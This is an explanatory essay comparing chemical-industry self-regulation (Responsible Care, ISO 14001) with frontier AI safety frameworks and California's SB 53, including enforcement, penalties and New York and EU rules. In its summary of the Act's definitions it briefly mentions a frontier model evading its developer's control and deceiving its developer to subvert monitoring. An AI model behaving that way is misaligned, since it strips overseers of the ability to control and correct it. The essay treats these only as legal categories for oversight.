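# Turning voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks into law: what Responsible Care and ISO 14001 predict

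## Voluntary safety programmes in chemicals, environmental management and frontier AI

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will assess its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with making a biological weapon, and how it will limit those risks. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty is called codification.

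Codified AI frameworks are too new to have much of a record, but researchers have closely studied two voluntary programmes with long records in other industries. Responsible Care is the chemical industry's code of environmental, health and safety management, which the US trade association has made a condition of membership since 1989. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems, which a site can adopt and have certified by an outside auditor. Researchers have examined who joins each programme and whether members then improve. Neither programme is a law, so applying their history to SB 53 requires an inference, and its strength depends partly on how closely the two programmes resemble frontier AI frameworks.

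### An industry with one reputation

In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured public opinion of the company at different distances from its plants. According to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), people within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself. People farther away judged Dow by their opinion of chemical companies in general, so the good conduct of Dow's own plants had practically no effect on what they thought. Jean Bélanger, who led the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association, said that if a paint company did something wrong, newspapers would blame "chemicals" in the next day's headlines and the whole industry would suffer.

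The firms share a reputation because the public does not tell them apart. Each firm bears part of the harm from the others' failures, so it has a reason to care how they behave, and the industry has a motive to regulate itself. But when the industry's reputation improves, every firm benefits, including those that spent nothing on improving it. A small producer with thin margins and no public brand might therefore do best to let the others pay.

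In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox argue that a very large company like Du Pont accounts for so much of the industry's reputation that it benefits from joining even when others free-ride. In *Policing Pollution* (1994), a study based mainly on Australia, Gunningham also describes large transnational companies as the force behind Responsible Care, and warns that their interests diverge from those of small and medium-sized firms.

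An industry can cause harm without acquiring a shared reputation. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) compares chemicals with pharmaceuticals. A 1998 study estimated that drug side effects killed more than 100,000 people a year in the United States, yet the public thought much better of drug makers than of chemical producers, and drug makers had no plans for a code. Nash attributes this to people experiencing the benefits of medicines themselves. Chemical producers sell mostly to other manufacturers, so people know about the risks of chemical plants but not about how chemicals are used in the things they buy.

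### Responsible Care

In 1979 the Canadian association drew up a one-page Statement of Policy on Responsible Care, which members did not have to sign. When the association later asked all its members to sign, several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that, even without a statute, a judge might use the statement as the standard of due diligence after an accident.

In 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, killing at least 3,000 people and injuring some 200,000, according to Gunningham. Moffet and colleagues report that the disaster and an unfavourable opinion poll persuaded the Canadian association to make commitment to the statement a condition of membership that year, and that specialist task forces then wrote codes of practice to give the statement some content.

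The American industry followed in October 1989. By the industry's own figures, the share of the US public with a favourable view of chemical companies had fallen from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA, later the American Chemistry Council) required all of its roughly 180 member firms, which together produced most of the industry's output, to adopt Responsible Care. Improving public opinion was one aim, but the association had existed since 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation, and Nash suggests that codes of this kind serve mainly to deflect it.

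The American programme had ten broad guiding principles and six codes. Under the principles, members promised, for instance, to respond to community concerns, to report hazards promptly to officials and the public, and to work with government on "responsible laws, regulations and standards". The codes listed over 100 management practices covering community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship, which means managing a product's effects after it leaves the plant.

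The Responsible Care codes prescribed activities but let each firm choose its own performance targets. The pollution prevention code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", preferably by cutting waste at its source, then by recycling it, then by treating it, but each firm decided how much to reduce. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

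Firms also did most of the checking themselves. Each year a firm assessed its own progress in implementing the codes, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the CMA. At first only a hired consultant knew how each member was doing, and there was no deadline. In 1996, Nash reports, the board set the end of 1999 as the date for full implementation and began giving the names of firms that were behind to one of its own committees. Board members and staff then contacted those firms and urged them to do more.

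From 1994, a member could also choose to have a visit from a verification team of chemical industry managers and selected outsiders, at least one of them from the local community. The team checked whether the company had, for example, a documented plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. About half the members had been through verification by July 2000. Outside audits became compulsory only in 2005.

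As for sanctions, the CMA's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently acted against Responsible Care. When King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association put its faith in embarrassment, and held thousands of meetings a year at which leading firms could find the lagging ones and lean on them. (King and Lenox went on to find that this was not enough.)

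One reason for the leniency was antitrust law, which often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other, but it can hardly be the whole reason. The chemical distributors' trade association, which had a similar code, terminated three memberships in 1995 for refusing to take part in outside verification, and nine more after it introduced on-site audits in 1998. The Canadian producers asked one member to leave for neglecting its duties to the public. Nash stresses that trade associations depend on members' dues and worry constantly about keeping members, which seems at least as likely an explanation.

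### ISO 14001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, launched ISO 14001 in 1996, according to ESG Today's *ISO Releases New Version of Flagship Environmental Management Standard*. The fourth and current edition dates from April 2026. Organisations of any size, in any industry, can adopt the standard for the whole business or for one part.

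The motive for adopting ISO 14001 also differs from the chemical industry's motive for adopting Responsible Care. A firm may want a certificate to keep a customer, even if it isn't worried about its competitors' conduct. In September 1999, Ford and General Motors announced that they would require certification from all their first-tier suppliers, the companies that sell to them directly.

ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), the text of the standard, bases environmental management on a repeating cycle called plan, do, check, act. In a hypothetical metal-plating shop, managers would plan by writing an environmental policy, identifying which of the shop's activities affect the environment, and setting objectives, such as 10% less metal in the waste water. They would do what they planned, then check by measuring the results against the policy and objectives and reporting them. They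 would act by correcting what went wrong and looking for improvements, then start the cycle again.

The shop chose the 10% target itself, because ISO 14001 sets no specific criteria for environmental performance. ISO states that two organisations doing similar work can have different goals and both conform, so a competitor aiming for 2% could hold the same certificate.

An organisation can conform to ISO 14001 without a certificate. It may declare its own conformity, ask its customers or another outside party to confirm it, or have a certification body carry out a formal audit. Certification bodies are independent of ISO, which does no auditing itself, and some seek accreditation from a national body that vouches for their competence.

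*Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 14001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, the association of national accreditation bodies, explains how little a certificate guarantees. A certificate gives confidence that the organisation can meet its own environmental policy, which must include commitments to obey the law and prevent pollution. It does not ensure that the organisation's current performance is as good as it could be. The audit is not a full check of legal compliance, and a certified site may still have accidents. A customer who sees the certificate therefore learns that the plating shop has a system for pursuing its goals, but not how much metal it puts down the drain.

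In its announcement of the 2026 edition of ISO 14001, ISO describes performance, rather than process, as "the defining measure". That may change what auditors ask about. But the standard still doesn't require any particular level of performance, so its basic design is the same as in the earlier editions that researchers studied.

### Frontier safety frameworks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. The AI company Anthropic adopted the first one on 19 September that year, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It chose that name because the policy required safeguards to keep pace as models were scaled up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists these three companies as the ones that already had detailed policies when governments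 took up the idea.

Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate measures, and explain how the company would stay below them. If no measures could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

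Each company was to define its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The companies reserved the right to change their approaches later if they said so publicly and gave reasons. The text contains no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments or never publishes a framework. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

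Most of these frameworks pair capability thresholds with safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added protections. Under OpenAI's framework at the end of 2025, for example, a model reached the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what was available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promised not to deploy such a model until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reached the higher "Critical" threshold, it also promised safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

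The two main kinds of safeguards are security for the model's weights and limits on deployment. Weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who steals them can run it without restrictions. Deployment limits restrict who may use the model and what it will do for them. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks included deployment safeguards, eleven included security for weights, and nine had capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

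Responsible Care and ISO 14001 have no counterpart to the halting conditions in frontier AI frameworks. Under Responsible Care, a chemical company promised to keep reducing its waste, but no amount of waste obliged it to shut a plant. A frontier framework can commit a developer not to release a model with a specified capability unless certain safeguards are in place. Such a promise defines a breach more clearly, although the developer writes the condition and usually also judges whether a model has met it.

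Companies assign that judgement to different people. In the versions that METR collected, executive officers made the decision at Microsoft, the chief scientist made it at Cohere, and the board or a board risk committee had the final say at Naver. Outside checks were more limited. OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators if it thought a deployment warranted deeper testing and if they were "available and feasible".

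Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review about once a year, and specified that it would cover whether the company had followed its procedures, not what they had achieved. This is quite close to what an ISO 14001 auditor does. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The company says that, from April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

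A breach of one of these policies was first a matter for the company itself. Anthropic had a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and OpenAI promised to investigate reports and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action".

### What can go wrong without penalties

Economists have long doubted that firms keep voluntary safety commitments when nobody punishes a breach. They question both which firms join such programmes and what those firms do afterwards. Both doubts assume that outsiders cannot easily see how a firm behaves, because membership cannot hide conduct that outsiders can see.

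Adverse selection is the tendency of poor performers to join a programme because membership hides their poor performance. Suppose that a solvent maker releases far more toxic waste than other firms of its size. Outside the programme it would stand out, and neighbours and reporters would know to put pressure on it. As a member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, it could point to the same codes and signed self-assessment as Du Pont. King and Lenox call this effect a "smoke screen". Dirty firms benefit from it more than clean firms do, and if enough of them join, membership no longer indicates good performance.

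Moral hazard is the tendency of members to reduce their effort once membership protects them from outside pressure. Even if the solvent maker joined in good faith, membership lets it argue after a leak that it followed accepted industry practice and so was not negligent. King and Lenox compare this protection to insurance, and like other insured parties the firm may become less careful, for instance by putting off replacing an old valve.

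Symbolic adoption means taking on the outward form of a programme without changing conduct. Nash describes a 1995 study of how 16 mid-sized chemical firms had responded to Responsible Care. Firms that the researchers labelled "drifters" said that the programme had little impact on them; they wrote down what they already did. "Promoters" used it mainly to advertise a strong environmental record. Symbolic adoption does not require bad faith, and King and Lenox allow that a firm may do it out of naivety. It differs from moral hazard in that the symbolic adopter carries on as before, while the insured firm does less than it would have done outside the programme.

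The same 16 firms also show that a programme need not be entirely symbolic, though they were more willing to police their business partners than themselves. Some used Responsible Care to change how they managed their plants. All of them, including the drifters, had set up audits of the carriers that transported their chemicals and had become more demanding towards their distributors.

The table compares the programmes as voluntary arrangements. It describes Responsible Care in the United States before 2005 and frontier frameworks before SB 53.

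| Programme | Who writes the targets | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Each firm, within codes written by the trade association | The firm itself, once a year; outside verification optional from 1994 | Pressure from other members; expulsion possible on paper |
| ISO 14001 | Each organisation, within ISO's requirements for a management system | Internal auditors, and a certification body if the organisation wants a certificate | The organisation must correct the fault; the certification body can withdraw the certificate |
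| Frontier safety frameworks | Each developer | The developer's own staff and executives; outside evaluators mostly at its invitation | Internal investigation and public criticism; no penalty in the Seoul commitments |

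## What SB 53 makes binding

SB 53 introduced fines for breaking promises that developers had until then policed themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) states at the start that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The Act therefore makes disclosure compulsory but lets developers decide most of the content.

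The framework that SB 53 requires a developer to write (the statutory framework) may differ from the developer's voluntary policy. A developer could keep a long policy on its website and write a shorter document for California. SB 53 requires the developer to follow the statutory framework, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would be harder to enforce.

### Who is covered

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 116 days. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that starts below the threshold can exceed it if the developer continues training it.

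A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins to train such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $400 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 would take on the heavier duties in January 2028. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

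All frontier developers must publish basic facts about the models they release and report serious incidents to the state. They must not make false statements about catastrophic risk or punish whistleblowers. The law requires a safety framework only from large developers. A developer above both thresholds cannot opt out, whereas a chemical company could avoid Responsible Care by leaving its trade association.

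The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk. The Act defines this narrowly. It must be foreseeable, and a material risk, that in a single incident a frontier model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage of over $1 billion. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

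A fixed number of operations may become a poor guide to danger as training becomes more efficient. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend any changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

### Ten topics without a minimum standard

The core duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Implementing presumably means setting up the staff and procedures that the framework calls for, and complying means following it in each case, though the Act defines neither word. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

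1. incorporating national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
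6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

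The list resembles the contents of the voluntary frameworks and covers subjects fairly thoroughly, but it sets no required level of safety. Under the second topic, one developer could set its biological threshold at a model that gives a novice meaningful help with a known pathogen, another could set it at a model that can design a new pathogen unaided, and both would have described their approach as required. The seventh topic requires developers to describe how they secure model weights but doesn't specify which attackers the security must be able to stop. The Act also doesn't fix how many outside evaluators a developer must use, how independent they must be or how much access they must get.

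SB 53 may not require developers to use outside evaluators. A developer might satisfy the fifth topic by stating in its framework that it relies on its own staff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill in roughly this way, writing that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

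ISO 14001 has the same gap, but under SB 53 a developer that misses a promise breaks the law. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to scrutinize the wording of every promise. A promise to commission an outside review every year is much easier to break than OpenAI's earlier promise of outside testing where evaluators were "available and feasible," because OpenAI could argue that the condition was never met.

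The Act also contains no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. If a developer commits in its statutory framework to halting deployment above some threshold, the duty to comply makes that commitment enforceable, but nothing in the ten topics requires the developer to make it.

### Revising the framework

A large developer must review its statutory framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The Act doesn't define "material". The term surely covers dropping a safety test and not correcting a job title, but whether it covers a change to the test's scope could be disputed.

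No official has to approve the change, and the Act sets no standard for the justification. A developer could give as its reason that a test was expensive or that competitors don't run it. Since the Seoul commitments already called for developers to give their reasons publicly, SB 53 mostly adds a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

### Reports to the public and the state

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller frontier developer's report contains little beyond basic product information: the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put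 all this in the model card or system card that developers usually publish with a model.

Deploying a model means making it available to someone outside the company, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model that only the developer's own staff use therefore needs no transparency report, however capable it is. For such models, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. The Act exempts them from California's public records law, so the public can't obtain them. An earlier draft of the bill would have required developers to disclose their internal-use assessments publicly.

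All frontier developers must also tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The Act defines four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
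- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident can occur before anyone is hurt. The theft of a leading model's weights would not count as one if the thief had not yet used them, although preventing such thefts is one of the framework's ten topics. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

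Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports. Incident reports are exempt from the public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary for the governor and the Legislature that doesn't name the companies. Outsiders who want to compare developers therefore have to rely mainly on what the developers publish.

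A developer may redact those publications where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and keep the full text for five years. The Act doesn't require anyone to check whether a redaction was necessary.

### False statements and whistleblowers

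No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its own framework. These bans cover statements outside the required documents, so a false claim in a chief executive's interview or a voluntary policy could violate them.

A statement is exempt if the speaker made it in good faith and it was also reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose an executive relies on an evaluator's signed report to announce that an outside test found no problem, and the evaluator later discovers an error. The exception should protect the developer in that case, but it should not protect an executive who sincerely believed that a test had taken place without ever asking.

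One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the Act, objected that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk. A reply pointed out that companies must still publish frameworks and risk summaries. But the objection still applies to interviews and blog posts, where companies can avoid the subject.

Employees may know what the company has left out. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports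 to journalists.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes these protections as also covering contractors, but legislators had removed contractors from the bill before the final vote. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who used it monthly, and report to officers and directors quarterly. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must meet a heavy burden, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Employees can bring these suits themselves, without waiting for the Attorney General.

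### Who can enforce it, and for how much

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a large developer liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it, so enforcement depends on that one official for everything except retaliation.

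Some summaries give a higher maximum penalty, probably because an earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million. Legislators cut it to $1 million before passing the bill. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) gives the correct cap in its summary of the signed Act.

The Act has no rule for counting violations. If a developer promised three outside tests and skipped them all, the Attorney General might claim one violation or three. The penalty section also applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but it faces no fine under this section if it doesn't.

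SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two states' rules.

### A promised test that never happens

Suppose a large developer's statutory framework contains this sentence: "An independent laboratory will test every new frontier model, before release, for its ability to help with biological weapons." The developer plans to release a model on 1 June, but in late May the laboratory is running behind, and managers decide not to wait for the test. What they have breached depends on whether they keep or change the sentence and on what they publish.

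| What the developer does | Duty breached |
|---|---|
| Leaves the promise in place, skips the test and reports honestly that no outside evaluator took part | To comply with its framework |
| Leaves the promise in place, skips the test and claims that the laboratory tested the model | To comply with its framework; not to make false statements |
| Leaves the promise in place, skips the test and omits outside evaluation from the transparency report | To comply with its framework; to publish a complete transparency report |
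| Deletes the promise, publishes the new framework with a truthful justification, then releases the model untested and reports that honestly | None |
| Deletes the promise, releases the model untested and publishes no new framework within 30 days | To publish a material modification and justify it |

The developer that openly deletes its promise does not violate the Act, although its model is as untested as the others. Its framework must still describe some approach to using third parties, but that need not be the one it deleted. It must also give its reasons for the change in writing, and anyone who kept the old version can compare the two. Deleting the promise after the release would not help, because the developer would already have failed to comply.

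The outcome is less certain during the 30-day period, because the Act doesn't specify which version of the framework applies then. If managers change the framework on 20 May, they have until 19 June to publish the new version. They could release the model on 1 June while the old promise was still on the website. The developer would argue that it complied with the framework as amended. The Attorney General could answer that a company can't rely on a version nobody outside it has seen, and that leaving the old promise online misled the public about its compliance. The developer would still have to disclose in its transparency report on 1 June that no outside evaluator took part.

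A safety employee who objects when the developer skips a test can report a violation of the Act only if the framework still promises that test. If the developer has properly deleted the promise, the employee must instead have reasonable cause to believe that the release poses a specific and substantial danger.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further than SB 53. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an annual outside audit. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that removed both provisions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed a law with an audit requirement.

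New York's ten topics match California's, but the wording differs slightly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. That might make a vague entry harder to defend, but the requirement still sets no minimum level of safety. Developers must comply with their frameworks and have the same 30 days to publish a material modification. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended act has no whistleblower section of its own.

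The larger difference is that New York gives a regulator continuing authority. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and add reporting requirements. SB 53 gives no California agency that general power. Large developers must register with the New York office and contribute to its costs. According to The Paypers' trade-press report *New York RAISE Act*, the office and a new research centre at Binghamton University will review the frameworks that companies submit. A developer that deleted the outside test from its framework would still comply with New York's act as written, but an official would probably read its explanation for the change.

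The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models that pose systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whatever their own frameworks promise. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the requirement. Signatories agree to write a safety and security framework, implement it and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. They can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while providers that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

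In the example, a signatory that deleted the promised test would have to do more than publish its reasons. The code calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and the signatory would still have a legal duty to mitigate the risk. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

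## Four views of what the older evidence predicts

SB 53 makes developers liable to a fine if they break promises that they still write themselves. The fine's effect will depend on why earlier voluntary programmes fell short, and people who accept the same facts disagree about that. King and Lenox found that Responsible Care's members improved no faster than other chemical firms, and blamed the lack of penalties. Others could conclude from the same result that the firms needed inspectors, legal minimum standards or more time.

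The four views imply different outcomes for the developer that promised an independent laboratory test of every new model. Depending on which view is right, the law will make the developer run the test, give it a reason to delete the promise, leave it free to run a weak test, or make little difference because its staff and rivals were already holding it to the promise.

### Voluntary programmes lacked penalties

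If nobody can punish a firm for skipping costly improvements, a manager who cares only about profit will skip them and expect competitors to do the same. *Motivating Management* (2005) describes the view of business behind this reasoning, which most American regulatory officials share. In this view, companies are "amoral calculators" that take expensive measures only when the law specifically requires them and they expect officials to detect a breach and punish it harshly.

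Groups that police themselves successfully often punish members who break the rules. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, gives several examples. In some New England lobstering communities, someone may cut the buoys off the traps of a person who overfishes. The medieval Champagne fairs threw out traders who broke their agreements, and the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised cheats.

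Chemical companies could hardly copy them, because antitrust law limits how they can punish competitors, and a firm that disliked a penalty could resign. SB 53 removes both obstacles. Lenox considers the general idea of the state requiring every firm to follow its industry's standards, and accepts that this would end free-riding.

King and Lenox compare the chemical industry with nuclear power. American nuclear operators have their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, a sociologist who studied the institute, called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The operators policed one another knowing that the regulator could step in if they failed.

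King and Lenox therefore suggest that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". Outsiders have less reason to go easy on a friend or to use a penalty against a rival. To be informed, they must be able to investigate how an individual firm performs. A state regulator or an independent certifier could fill the role. King and Lenox also include journalists and campaign groups, since publishing a firm's record can bring public anger or a regulator's attention.

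King later listed the ingredients in order in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The first is a direct way to punish firms that break the agreement, the second is clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and the third is forums where members can negotiate new rules. SB 53 provides the punishment but much less of the checking, and the Attorney General can't sue over a skipped laboratory test without knowing about it.

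State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, is more optimistic about it than King's list, read strictly, would justify. In February 2026 he said that it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), though he thought it too early to judge a law that had been in force for a month. Anthropic also supported the bill. Their position has a clear basis in the theory, because the law holds every large developer to its published framework, including any that would rather let its competitors pay for safety. But Wiener also predicted that outside audits, which his earlier bill had included, could return under California's next governor, so he too may doubt that penalties are enough.

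### Enforceable promises may shrink

A penalty can change what a firm promises as well as what it does, because the firm's own wording determines its legal risk.

Suppose the developer releases five models a year and is 90% sure, each time, that the laboratory will finish before the release date. If the delays are independent, the chance of missing at least one test in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A missed test, which meant some embarrassment while the promise was voluntary, could now lead to a lawsuit and a fine, yet the developer gets little more credit for the promise than before. A cautious lawyer would add "where feasible" to the promise or remove it.

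The same lawyer would leave alone a promise to do something the company already does every week. The promises most at risk are those a developer means to keep but can't be certain of keeping, and they are likely to include the ambitious ones. Enforcement could therefore produce a record of excellent compliance with a framework that requires very little.

Parts of this argument appear in the older literature. The Canadian chemical firms whose lawyers were wary of a one-page statement are an early example. Gunningham describes how the trade associations had to choose between weak Responsible Care standards and a smaller membership, because more companies would leave as the standards got tougher. Nash mentions reports that some American firms resigned when the association pressed them about their progress. A large AI developer cannot leave in this way, so any similar effect should show up in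 the text of its framework.

Companies that set their own targets may also aim low from the start. *The role of self-regulation*, an article from the environmental news service edie, notes a common suspicion that such targets are laxer than those a regulator would set. All these writers were discussing voluntary programmes, however, so applying their work to a law that enforces a company's own promises is an inference. People have made the argument about SB 53 informally, as in the online objection to its ban on false statements.

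There are two good replies. First, a developer that deletes a promise must defend the change in public, which might deter a company with a reputation to protect. This does nothing, however, about a promise that the company would have made but, on legal advice, never wrote down. Second, some promises should be deleted. If the developer never intended to wait for the laboratory, deleting the sentence makes the public no less safe and gives it a more accurate idea of what the company will do.

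### Penalties need minimum standards and independent checks

Gunningham starts from the same problem as King and Lenox, that some firms will free-ride on the others' efforts. He considers three ways to make them contribute: the trade association could police its members, companies could put pressure on each other, or the state could step in. He expects associations to refuse to police their members and thinks pressure among companies is useful but largely untried, which leaves state intervention.

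He proposed a system he called co-regulation, in which the law would set minimum outcomes and the industry would work out how to reach them. He did not want inspectors to dictate how each plant should run. The law might limit how much solvent a plant may release, for example, while the industry's code recommended a way of sealing the tanks. A company could seal its tanks differently, but if challenged, it would have to prove that its method was as good as the code's.

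Firms outside the programme would face standards at least as tough, so they would gain nothing by refusing to join. The government would stop routine inspections of members and rely instead on third-party audits and periodic reviews of their monitoring results. It could then send its inspectors to the firms that had refused to join, which were often the worst polluters. Local communities would take part through advisory panels and access to information about the plants. Gunningham calls this arrangement tripartite because government and outside parties both oversee the industry.

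His scheme resembles "enforced self-regulation", which the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in 1982. In Braithwaite's model, the government makes each company write its own rules. An agency then approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, and citizens' groups can comment while it decides. The company employs its own inspectors, and government inspectors check that they are independent and tough enough. The state can punish breaches of the approved rules.

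SB 53 includes the beginning and end of this procedure but omits the approval in between. In Braithwaite's model, an official who noticed that the laboratory test had disappeared could refuse to approve the new version. This power directly addresses the worry about shrinking promises, and New York's plan to have officials review frameworks is a small step towards it.

Without a minimum standard, a developer can also keep its promise of independent testing and learn almost nothing. It could give the laboratory two days with the model and allow only questions that the model's safeguards already block. The developer would have done what its framework said, so the Attorney General would have no obvious breach to pursue. Gunningham's approach would require someone other than the developer to decide what an adequate test involves.

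It also requires auditors who are free to displease their clients. Gunningham worried about this in Australia in the early 1990s, where environmental auditors were few, got most of their work from private companies and had no accreditation standards. California has begun to deal with a similar problem in AI through two new laws, which the law firm WilmerHale describes in an article on Mondaq (2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from carrying out the audits the law covers. From 2029, registered auditors must meet requirements for independence and transparency and keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with laws and standards.

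These measures could make an auditor more trustworthy, but licensing auditors provides only half of what Gunningham wanted, because an auditor also needs a standard to audit against. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would mostly compare the developer's conduct with the developer's own document.

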